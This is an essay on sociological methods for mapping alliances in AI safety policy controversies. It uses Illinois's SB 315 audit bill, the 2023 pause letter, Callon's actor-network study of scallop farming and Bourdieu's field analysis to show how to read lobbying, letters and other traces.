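# Mapping alliances among AI developers, regulators and critics in safety controversies

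## What an alliance is and what traces it leaves

Mapping alliances in AI safety controversies means working out which companies, public bodies, researchers and campaign groups take the same side in disputes over the risks of artificial intelligence, and whether they have agreed to do so. Sociologists and political scientists developed the methods by studying older disputes, many about the environment and science policy. These methods are hard to apply to AI because companies that compete for customers and staff sometimes ask for the same law, while the association that lobbies for them asks for something else.

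That happened in Illinois in May 2026, when the state legislature passed Senate Bill 315. The bill requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor to check every year that they follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the rival systems ChatGPT and Claude, supported the bill throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, and the House passed it 110 to 0. A week earlier, TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, had raised the concern with a Senate committee that the audits would force private firms into "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. TechNet had at some point announced that both companies had joined, though the announcements don't prove that either still belonged in 2026. NYU Stern Center for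 Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and CCIA (2026) asked for a veto. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic are allies. A month earlier, OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic had opposed it (Fortune, 2026). The bill would have shielded frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in property damage.

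### Agreeing and acting together

A controversy is an unresolved public dispute over the facts, the stakes and who may speak on them. *Reassembling Rubbish* quotes the sociologist Tommaso Venturini, who describes it as a situation where actors disagree, "or better, agree on their disagreement". An actor is any person or organisation that takes part. A tie is a recorded link between two actors, such as a joint letter, a payment, a co-authored paper or a claim that both make.

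Two actors are aligned when they take the same position, even if they have never been in contact. They coordinate when they act together by arrangement. People use "coalition" loosely for any aligned group, but in the strict sense its members must also coordinate. The strict sense comes from the political scientist Paul Sabatier. His definition, reproduced in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions*, requires members to share a set of beliefs and show "a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity" over time. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) likewise define coalitions by shared core beliefs about policy and patterns of coordination. Whether a group meets Sabatier's definition depends heavily on what counts as "nontrivial", and the definition sets no threshold.

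Agreement alone is poor evidence of coordination. It counts as evidence only to the extent that it would have been less likely without coordination, and actors often agree without any contact. Suppose that two laboratories decide independently whether to support a bill, and that each supports it with probability $p$. They take the same side with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. A researcher who links two actors for every position they share will therefore link many that have had no contact. Shared circumstances can make such agreement even more likely. Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on laws that California and New York had passed in 2025, so both companies already faced most of its duties elsewhere, and each had its own reason to want the states to match.

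Nothing on the public record of SB 315 meets that standard. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both testified in support, and that legislators amended the bill after requests from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. This shows that each of them was in contact with legislators, not that Anthropic and OpenAI were in contact with each other. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic also claims to have been the first laboratory to support the bill, which sounds more like competing for credit than announcing a joint campaign. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the two companies again took different sides in Massachusetts,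 where senators proposed independent evaluations every four months. One agreement in three is about what coin tosses would produce, though the three are hardly a fair sample, since journalists have more reason to write about a quarrel than about a bill on which everyone agrees.

Better evidence would be a jointly drafted text, a record of meetings, or a concession that one company made for the other's sake and to its own disadvantage. The same behaviour over several bills would be stronger still.

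Actors who agree on little can also coordinate. The advocacy coalition framework, the theory that grew out of Sabatier's work, distinguishes coordination among allies, who share core beliefs, from coordination among rivals, who share only a commitment to dealing with the issue (Public Welfare Foundation, 2025). In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. If true, this is coordination among rivals. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that the other two companies did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on OpenAI's word alone. The same article reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both called for immediate action on AI safety. They agree on that point, but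 it would take much more evidence to show that they had planned anything together.

### Who takes part, and what they mean by safety

The cast is large, and most disputes involve only some of it.

- Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.
- Chip and cloud firms, such as Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, make or rent out the computing power that developers need.
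- Investors, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, fund AI companies and also take public positions on bills.
- Trade associations, such as TechNet, NetChoice and CCIA, lobby on behalf of many firms at once.
- Legislatures write the rules; in the United States that means Congress and fifty states.
- Regulators enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles competition and consumer protection nationally, and only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 315's penalties.
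- Government AI security institutes, Britain's being the best known, test advanced models for the state but do not license them.
- Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models independently, often with access that the developers grant.
- Safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, campaign for limits on advanced AI because they fear a catastrophe.
- Ethics and civil-rights groups, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, work on discrimination and other harms from systems already in use.
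- Unions bargain and lobby over jobs, pay and surveillance at work.
- The wider public votes, buys, sues and answers polls, but mostly enters these disputes through others who claim to speak for it.

Nearly all developers, regulators and critics favour "safety", but they mean different things by it. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treats safety as preventing unintended harm, including discrimination, from systems working under ordinary conditions. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was about models causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either standard and fail the other. Wang explains that safety is a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that lets different communities work together on a loose common understanding without settling a definition.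 For a chip maker, safety may mean export controls on its products, while a union will ask about displaced workers. At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures doesn't face an existential threat too.

If a researcher records "supports AI safety" as a shared position, the map will link groups that want quite different laws. A more specific position, such as "supports annual third-party audits of frontier developers", is much better to record.

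### The traces

Controversies suit this kind of research because they leave a written record. According to Diggit Magazine's *Tommaso Venturini on Controversy Mapping*, actors who would otherwise leave a technology unexamined have to share information and make their views explicit. Each kind of document they produce leaves some things out.

Public statements are the easiest traces to collect, but they show the position an actor wants others to see, and they tend to lose the conditions attached to it. NDTV Profit listed a federal framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan among the measures that OpenAI favours. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* specifies that the company backed the audit requirement in their FRONTIER Act but had not endorsed the whole bill. Positions also change after the fact. WIRED reported that Lehane later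 called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the company had never supported the bill's liability shield. Researchers would place OpenAI on different sides of that clause depending on whether they coded the April statement or the correction. Other actors say nothing. When the Illinois House passed SB 315, Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply to reporters, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Their silence could mean opposition, indifference or a delay in responding.

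When a trade association makes the statement, it is even harder to tell whose position it expresses. NetChoice (2026) ended its testimony against SB 315 by noting that its views do not necessarily represent those of its members. Firms join such associations for several reasons. Axios (2024) described members as wanting TechNet's support and its help in fighting off bills they dislike, and a company can value that help while disagreeing with the association about one bill. Membership is a real tie, but a researcher cannot assume that each member shares the association's position.

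Open letters come closer to proving coordination, since somebody had to write the text and collect the names. On September 16, 2026, a long list of organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, published the letter (ARI, 2026). The other signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, alongside Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. These groups do not normally campaign on the same things. The letter does not show who drafted it, who refused to sign, or what the drafters dropped to keep every signatory's support. The signatories call their demands a minimum, which suggests that some of them wanted more.

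Politicians also publish lists of supporters, which look similar but are weaker evidence of an alliance. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 entries, including Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice and TechNet. OpenAI and Anthropic are absent, but that doesn't mean they oppose the framework. The listed organisations may not have spoken to one another, since each may have dealt only with the senator's staff.

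Consultation responses and legislative testimony give reasons as well as positions, often at length and on the same question, so researchers can compare them. NetChoice (2026) used an FTC consultation in July 2026 to ask for legal protection for companies that adopt safeguards in good faith, and for a national law that would override state laws. NetChoice's testimony on SB 315 and CCIA's veto request both profess support for thoughtful "approaches to artificial intelligence governance that promote trust". Two organisations seldom choose the same eight words by chance, so the overlap is stronger evidence of contact than the shared position is. It is not conclusive, because one may have copied the other's published text or both may have used a stock industry phrase. Consultations miss anyone who prefers a private meeting, and almost anyone can add to some official registers. Illinois takes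 "witness slips", short forms on which people register their position on a bill. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details*, people can file one without an account, so the number of slips reflects effort at least as much as opinion.

One advantage of lobbying and donation records is that filers face penalties for lying. In the United States, a federal lobbying report names the client, the lobbyists, the bills and the chambers or agencies they approached, but it need not state which side the client took. Disclosure forms for political money have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California filing that the company's official certified under penalty of perjury, covers who is behind a limited liability company but not what the company hoped to achieve. Money that passes through nonprofits that keep their donors private may never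 appear in the records. Influence can also change a law without leaving a record of who exerted it. New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement like Illinois's, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Leaks occasionally fill these gaps. In October 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that a leaked bill had put Anthropic on the defensive.

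Co-authorship is good evidence that people worked together on research, but weak evidence about their politics. Researchers write with former colleagues and students, and a paper can appear long after the collaboration ended. Shared membership of a technical body is even weaker evidence, because the members can be too varied for anyone to call them a coalition. For example, NIST (2024), the federal standards agency, lists OpenAI, Meta and METR alongside the National Fair Housing Alliance, Northrop Grumman and the New York Public Library as members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium.

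People who move between laboratories, evaluators and government create personal ties between those organizations and carry knowledge from one employer to another. Their moves do not show why they left. A researcher who resigns in protest and one who joins an agency to represent the company's view appear as the same line on a network diagram.

Contracts establish dependence, which may or may not make the parties friendly. When TechNet welcomed the data supplier Scale AI, its announcement listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US Army among the organisations that rely on Scale. A map of contracts would therefore place the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic two steps apart, linked through Scale, but would not show their politics. The leverage usually lies in the contract terms, which are mostly confidential.

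Lawsuits are public, dated and expensive, which makes them some of the more trustworthy signs of conflict. Briefs filed by outsiders are decent signs of support, but the support may extend only to one legal point. NetChoice filed a brief urging a federal appeals court to accept Anthropic's appeal in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors, but it also fought SB 315, the audit bill that Anthropic endorsed. TechNet and CCIA, which both criticized the bill's audit clause, joined a brief in Anthropic's suit against the US Department of War. A map that combined all these ties regardless of subject would put Anthropic close to the associations, while an equally accurate map of SB 315 alone would put them far apart.

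### Four ways to read the traces

Researchers turn such traces into a map in four main ways. In actor-network theory, they follow the associations between people, organisations and technical objects, without deciding in advance which of them matter. Field theory, from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, locates actors by the resources they hold, such as money, credentials and contacts, and relates what they say to their position in the field. Work on advocacy coalitions and discourse networks groups actors by the claims and beliefs they share. In interest-based accounts, researchers ask who would gain from a rule, as FTC chair Andrew Ferguson did in September 2026 when he said the AI companies' wish for an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat digging".

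The approaches disagree about what can count as an actor. An actor-network researcher would put the computing threshold in SB 315 on the map because it helps determine which companies the law binds, while the other approaches would treat it as something the actors argue over. They also disagree about causes, such as whether OpenAI and Anthropic backed the audits out of conviction, because of their standing among other firms, or because audits cost them less than they cost a challenger. Finally, they differ on whether alliances exist before a controversy or form during it, and on how much contact, if any, a group needs to count as a coalition.

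## Tracing associations between people, organisations and technical objects

Actor-network theorists hold that actors form alliances during a controversy, so a researcher who sorts them into camps beforehand assumes what the research is meant to establish. In Illinois, grouping OpenAI and Anthropic as "AI companies" would have put them on the same side, which was true of the audit bill but not the liability bill. The French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, who laid the basis of the theory in the early 1980s, advised researchers to follow the actors by recording whom they approach, what they ask for and which tools they rely on, and to look for groups only at the end.

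The best argument for tracing associations is that actors often don't know what they want until a dispute forces them to decide. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, gives the example of Renault. When the French electricity company EDF announced that electric vehicle use would inevitably grow by the end of the century, nobody could have said what Renault really wanted, because the carmaker's position was itself in dispute. OpenAI's stance on the liability shield in SB 3444 was similarly hard to determine.

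Callon asks observers to follow three rules. They stay neutral about the participants' technical claims and also about what the participants say of each other and of society. They describe people and things in the same vocabulary. They don't decide in advance which causes are social and which are natural.

### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

By the early 1970s, overfishing, starfish and a run of hard winters had almost wiped out the scallop stock at Brest, in Brittany, and catches in St Brieuc Bay were falling too. Three marine researchers had seen growers in Japan hang collectors in the sea, where scallop larvae anchored and grew out of reach of predators until they were big enough to sow on the seabed. They wanted to know whether the Breton species would anchor the same way. Callon follows the researchers through four "moments", which can overlap.

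Callon calls the opening move problematisation, which means defining a problem so that other people need you to solve it. The researchers described the fishermen as ruining themselves but understanding their long-term interests, their scientific colleagues as eager to learn about a neglected species, and the scallops as having larvae that could anchor. On this account, the fishermen could secure an income, the scientists could gain knowledge and the scallops could survive only if somebody found out how the larvae anchored, which the three researchers offered to do. Their research programme became what he calls an obligatory passage point, which all the others must go through to get what they want.

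At this stage the alliance was only a plan. To make it real, the researchers had to come between each ally and whatever might draw it away, which Callon calls interessement. In his notation, A interests B by cutting or weakening B's links with C, D and E. For the larvae, the researchers used a line of fine netted bags that kept out starfish and sheltered the larvae from currents and dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, they held a series of meetings and showed graphs of the declining stock.

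Enrolment follows if the devices work and the others take on the roles assigned to them. With the larvae, this took much trial and error. The researchers learned that more larvae anchored where the tidal currents were weakest and within five metres of the sea floor, and that collectors made of straw or broom slowed their growth. The scientific colleagues accepted that enough larvae had anchored, provided that the three researchers acknowledged earlier work which had predicted it. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

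The fourth moment, mobilisation, concerns who speaks for whom. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates represented the fishermen, and a few conference attendees represented the discipline. By November 1974, three men in a lecture theatre at Brest could speak for all three groups.

The alliance later broke down. In the following years the collectors stayed almost empty. The fishermen's delegates had agreed to the plan, but one Christmas Eve the fishermen dredged the protected area where the researchers had put the first young scallops. Callon calls this dissidence, and he expects it, since any spokesman can turn out not to represent the people he speaks for.

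Callon calls the whole process translation, in which one actor restates the interests of others in its own terms so that they support its aim. The researchers had to persuade the fishermen's delegates to exchange a short-term interest for a long-term one, because the fishermen did not already want a restocking programme. The exchange lasted until the first good catch. In this account, interests are partly a product of alliance-building, so they are a poor starting point for explaining it.

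In controversy mapping, something has agency if it makes an observable difference to a situation, whether or not it intends anything. Callon makes only this modest claim when he treats the scallops as actors. He has been much mocked for it, and he invites more mockery by often writing that the researchers "negotiated" with larvae, when he is describing people changing depths and materials until the animals settled. But the project's failure would be hard to explain in a history that listed only the people. The computing threshold in SB 315 has agency by the same definition.

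### From statements to a network

Latour turned these ideas into a method called controversy mapping, which he taught to students, and Tommaso Venturini and Anders Kristian Munk later wrote a field guide to it. The researcher picks a dispute that is still open and collects statements from every side, including minor participants whom the press ignores. The researcher traces each statement to the documents its author relied on, and uses those to find the people, organisations and objects that the participants themselves treat as making a difference. The researcher then records the date and type of each tie between them, draws the network, and returns to the documents with questions that arise from the drawing.

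Munk, Jacomy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond artificial intelligence controversies*, carried out the later steps on a very large scale. They took 1,004,003 abstracts from Scopus, a database of scientific journals, published between 2011 and 2021 and mentioning algorithms, machine learning or AI. Software extracted the nouns, names, keywords and disciplines and linked any two that occurred in the same article. In a million abstracts nearly everything occurs with nearly everything else at some point, so they kept only the links with high pointwise mutual information:

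$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of articles containing both terms, and $p(x)p(y)$ is the share that would contain both if the terms occurred independently. Suppose that 10% of articles mention audits and 5% mention Illinois. By chance 0.5% would mention both, so if 2% do, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2. This correction matters because common terms often appear together by chance. PMI is biased towards rare terms, however, since two that appear together only once can get a very high score.

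The filtered network had 7,562 terms and 85,215 links, and 86.56% of the abstracts contained at least one of the terms. A layout program drew linked terms close together. Munk and colleagues then read samples of abstracts for 166 tightly linked groups of terms and labelled each group by hand. The reading was necessary because two of the groups came from wording particular to Springer and to open-access publications and had nothing to do with algorithms. Stock phrases in lobbying texts could mislead a researcher in the same way. Distances on such a map also need careful interpretation, because flattening a network onto a page separates some closely linked groups.

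### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is a good test of the four moments because it was an open attempt to build an alliance. In the letter, published on March 22, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

The drafters described the laboratories as locked in a race that nobody controlled, and governments as able to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop by themselves. They presented the public as having a right to decisions that should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". They made the pause the obligatory passage point for anyone who wanted to enjoy the benefits of AI safely. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth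 of computing power. The drafters quoted this and added, "We agree. That point is now." This is a clear case of translation, because it turned a cautious remark about the future into support for a demand that OpenAI had not made. The first footnote lists the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, on the harms of large language models, next to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on machines that escape human control. The drafters could enlist these academics in a similar way, without needing their permission.

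GPT-4 counts as an actor here in the modest sense that the drafters used it as a threshold, which let most AI research continue. However, they offered no test of what "more powerful" meant.

Interessement required the institute to weaken each laboratory's fear of falling behind. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, so that no company would lose by stopping. Its approach to researchers was more personal. According to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), the institute contacted hundreds of prominent people and collected their signatures weeks before publication.

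The letter enrolled many individuals. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories within a week of the letter's date, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also lists engineers at DeepMind. A map that separated builders from critics in advance would have had no place for these company heads and engineers. However, an engineer's signature does not enrol the employer. Some people also refused to sign even though they supported the letter's direction. *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, called the letter a step in the right direction but refused to sign because six months was far too little.

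Even the number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 within two months, while a later copy of the Future of Life Institute's page shows 31,810. The institute says it checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. These checks may account for some of the difference, though neither source explains it.

### Why people signed

Mobilisation depends on whether the institute could speak for the people who signed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

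Some signatories wanted to give developers an excuse to be careful; the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover". Others hoped to push regulators into acting or to make the public pay attention. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the market, but they otherwise disagreed widely. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work. James Koppel, a software researcher, considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop. A network diagram would link both men to the same demand without showing this disagreement.

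The study is a course paper without peer review, and its authors admit that their sample is tiny and biased. About a quarter of the people they emailed replied, and they wrote to extra people at MIT because an MIT address would get through. Most of the interviews also took place a month or more after publication, when signatories could easily say they had never expected a pause. I would not infer from 37 replies what share of all signatories had doubts. But the study has more than a handful of clear cases, which is enough to show that a signature can conceal opposite views.

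A shared signature is therefore a weak tie, and a researcher should label it with only what all the signatories shared, here something like "wanted AI development to slow down or get more scrutiny". Organisers can also word a letter to accommodate people with different views. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the wording of a July 2026 letter by employees of AI companies let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

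The laboratories did not pause after the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked them to. Elon Musk, its best-known signatory, launched xAI the same year, and the company now trains frontier models itself. In Michel Callon's 1986 study of scallop farming in St Brieuc Bay, fishermen similarly broke an alliance by catching the scallops their representatives had agreed to protect.

### What the Shaping AI project found

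Shaping AI is the largest effort to map AI disputes in this tradition. Its teams in Britain, France, Germany and Canada covered the years 2012 to 2022. Between 2021 and 2023, they asked experts in all four countries to name the most important AI controversies, including overlooked ones. *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) reports on this consultation.

Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) reports the British results. In autumn 2021 the experts named facial recognition most often, but many of their complaints concerned how companies build AI: opaque systems, data taken without consent, exploited workers and corporate control of research. One of the project's articles calls AI a "super-controversy". The term suits these answers because disputes about quite different products involve the same few complaints about the industry.

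The British team then traced five of the disputes through Twitter conversations. On March 10, 2023, less than two weeks before the pause letter, it invited around 35 experts from research, government, industry, activism and the arts to a workshop in London to judge them. *The Shape-Shifter* (Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, 2026) describes how small groups each received a dossier on one dispute and used cardboard strips, plasticine and notes to give it a shape along five axes: relevance, participation, situatedness (how local or global the issue was), power and solvability. The groups then reshaped their models to show the dispute they would have preferred.

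| Dispute | Prominent on Twitter | Participants, in the workshop's judgement | Who held power |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts | Media, activists | Experts and policymakers | Few |
| Hospital data that Britain's NHS shared with DeepMind | Activists, professionals | Experts and publics | Relatively few |
| Predicting sexual orientation from photographs | Researchers, activists | Experts and everybody | Few |
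| Whether machine learning can lead to general AI | Industry, researchers | Experts | Mostly few |
| Large language models | Industry, researchers | Experts | Few |

The prominent actors differ from row to row, which supports the advice not to define the camps in advance. Activists are prominent in the disputes over particular uses, and industry in the two about the technology itself. Policymakers were prominent on Twitter only in the NHS case. The last column is less informative than it looks, because the answers are nearly identical across disputes and the organisers had drawn on a community of experts who had already named corporate power as a problem.

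Newspapers gave such disputes less room than the experts did. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, from the Canadian team, found that Canada's press put AI's potential benefits ahead of its risks. Munk and colleagues connect this with Callon's idea of a "cold" situation, in which nobody disputes what the problems and solutions are. Gobbo and colleagues cite research that found most reports on AI in the business and finance pages, where readers are unlikely to encounter campaigners.

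Adding more expert voices may not remedy this. Munk and colleagues searched their million abstracts for 18 issues on which AI is known to be controversial, such as fakes. Scientists rarely wrote about AI in general. They overwhelmingly presented algorithms as solving problems, and when an algorithm caused a problem, they usually proposed another algorithm to fix it. The corpus probably understates how critical academics are, because researchers use abstracts to advertise their solutions and Scopus covers the social sciences and humanities poorly. Still, a researcher who followed these experts would find very little controversy to map.

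### When promoters announce the controversy

Controversy mapping relies on disputes to reveal hidden connections. With AI, some of the technology's promoters have announced the controversy themselves, although one would expect promoters to play a dispute down and critics to play it up. Heads of AI companies signed the pause letter, and its drafters cited "top AI labs" as acknowledging profound risks. Shaping AI complained in April 2023 that Musk and other industry figures were dominating the debate with their letter, although experts had identified many problems with the same systems years before.

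Critics quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review suspect that industry leaders exaggerate the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)stable diffusions*, add that publicity also matters economically, because the big AI firms probably could not afford the computing costs of their models without the attention and hope around them. Neither source shows that warnings of catastrophe bring in money, and a company head can be sincerely frightened of a product and still profit from saying so.

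If promoters of AI can start a controversy, its existence no longer shows that critics have forced an issue into public view, and a researcher who follows the most prominent statements will mostly be following the industry. This is a problem for the method whatever the promoters' motives are. People who warn about AI are also not necessarily its opponents.

Some of the Shaping AI researchers responded by no longer relying on observation alone. In what they call controversy elicitation, they invite experts and the public to raise disputes that the media have missed, as in the London workshop. This may well uncover disputes that press archives don't contain. But the researcher loses the neutrality that Callon asked for, because the project's guiding question, how to get from the AI controversies we have to those we need, requires somebody to decide what we need. *Artificial Intelligence as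 Political Antagonism*, a preprint written in reply, goes further and disputes that public engagement with AI is mainly a technical controversy. It interprets the media record as a displaced form of political antagonism, so on its account better-organised discussion would not remove the conflict.

### Objections and replies

In practice, associations can be traced indefinitely. The pause letter leads to GPT-4, GPT-4 to the chips that trained it, and the chips to factories, power stations and trade policy. Callon limited his account to actors that his three researchers had themselves invoked. This rule keeps the map finite but makes it depend on where the study starts. A study that began with the fishermen might have put the price of scallops at Christmas at its centre and the larvae at its edge. Munk and colleagues' cut-off for weak links is easier to repeat, but somebody still has to choose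 the threshold. Starting from several opponents and comparing the maps would at least show which ties depend on the starting point.

In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, whatever they dispute about it, and argues that its reputation for controversy helps to keep it one. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes, she attributes this to a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". Bender (2026) gives evidence that the label is loose, since it covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation, face matching and chatbots. A researcher who maps "the AI controversy" therefore helps the promoters by placing one object in the middle and arranging everyone around it.

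Munk and colleagues accept much of this. They take up Suchman's question of which problem a technology is supposed to solve, and according to whom, and propose treating AI as a political situation instead of as something inherently controversial. A map of alliances would then centre on a particular system or rule, such as the COMPAS score or an annual audit. But the actors themselves say "AI", and researchers using this method are not supposed to correct them. One solution is to study the word as part of the alliance-building. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) does this by analysing "AI" as a mobilising political concept in the statements of influential technology commentators. The pause letter fits this approach, since a narrower word might have lost the support of either Vardi or Koppel.

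The most damaging objection to the scallop study concerns inequality. Callon writes that where his three researchers came from, and why they acted, is "of little importance" at the start. Yet they had a research institute behind them, had travelled to Japan and could address a scientific conference, while the fishermen had delegates and boats. Callon replies that power itself needs explaining, and that his account shows how a few people gain the right to speak for many. It does so for the years he covers, but it cannot explain why these three were in a position to try, or why a letter from the Future of Life Institute reached hundreds of eminent researchers when one from a data workers' union might not have. To explain that, a researcher has to know what resources each actor had before the dispute began, which Bourdieu called capital.

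## Locating actors by the resources they hold

Field analysts expect the resources actors had before a dispute to explain both which side they take and how many people they can reach. Actors with similar resources have similar reasons to defend or attack the existing order, so they tend to end up on the same side even if they have never been in contact.

If this is right, a researcher can predict alliances instead of just recording them. Budgets, degrees, past employers and committee seats are on file before a controversy begins, and were recorded for other purposes, so the researcher can test predictions based on them against the sides people later take. A network drawn from signatures doesn't allow this test, because the researcher has built it from the same sides that need explaining.

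In *Researching Elites and Power*, Denord, Palme and Réau write that the social sciences treat every type of power as an unequal distribution of resources that institutions make legitimate. For example, a doctorate or a seat on an advisory board carries weight because a university or a government backs it.

### Fields and capital

In Bourdieu's sociology, a field is an arena in which actors with unequal resources compete over a common stake. Economists, for example, compete over what counts as good economics. In AI safety, the stake might be the authority to decide which risks matter and when a company has dealt with them.

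Capital is any resource that counts in the field. Bourdieu distinguished economic capital (money and assets), cultural capital (credentials and knowledge) and social capital (contacts and memberships), and each field also has a capital of its own, such as scientific reputation among scientists. Any of these becomes symbolic capital once others accept it as deserved, as they do with a major prize. Actors differ in the amount and mix of capital they have. A foundation and a university institute might have about the same influence in a debate, the foundation because of its money and the institute because of its citations.

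Two conflicts follow from this. The first is between actors with plenty of the field's own capital, who tend to defend the rules under which they acquired it, and those with little, who are better placed to contest them. The second is over autonomy, a field's capacity to judge work by its own standards despite outside pressure. In an autonomous AI safety field, other safety researchers would decide whether an evaluation was any good, no matter who paid for it. The sponsor's opinion would count for more if the field had little autonomy.

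Bourdieu expected the pattern of actors' positions to resemble the pattern of their position-takings, which are the things they say and do in a dispute. He called this resemblance a homology. Politika's *Field* stresses that researchers have to investigate the match each time. The match can arise without actors calculating their interests, because people improvise from habits of judgement they absorb from their upbringing and training. Bourdieu called these habits habitus. Someone who has spent ten years in university laboratories may find it obvious that companies should publish their safety tests, without noticing that publication rewards people with her skills.

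The American sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam adapted the idea to collective action. In what they call a strategic action field, incumbents have disproportionate influence, and the rules tend to favour them. Challengers know the rules and mostly comply, but they have a different order in mind and wait for a chance to bring it about. Governance units, such as certification boards, are bodies inside the field that monitor compliance and usually help keep the incumbents in place. State regulators are outside the field but can disrupt it.

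These labels depend on which field a researcher is studying. OpenAI is an incumbent among AI developers but a newcomer among the companies that lobby Congress. The labels could also apply to auditors under SB 315, the Illinois audit bill, which makes developers hire their own. If a few auditing firms come to depend on the largest laboratories for work, they could become a governance unit in Fligstein and McAdam's sense, even if legislators did not intend this.

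### From careers to a map

A researcher first decides who belongs to the field, then collects the same facts about every member, from biographies for people and from accounts and staff lists for organisations. The researcher sorts these facts into categories and usually analyses them with multiple correspondence analysis (MCA), which the French mathematician Jean-Paul Benzécri and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s. MCA places actors closer together the more similar their profiles are. The researcher adds the actors' stances only at the end.

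Politika's *Multiple Correspondence Analysis* demonstrates the technique on the 33 members of the French government in January 2016. Its table records each minister's sex, age group, education, declared assets and number of earlier mentions in the newspaper *Le Monde*. These five variables have 14 categories in total, so each minister's row contains 14 ones and zeros.

The squared distance between two actors $i$ and $i'$ is

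$$d^2(i,i')=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q\,:\,i\text{ and }i'\text{ differ}}\left(\frac{1}{f_q}+\frac{1}{f'_q}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the number of variables, and $f_q$ and $f'_q$ are the shares of all actors that fall into the two actors' categories on variable $q$. Variables on which they agree add nothing.

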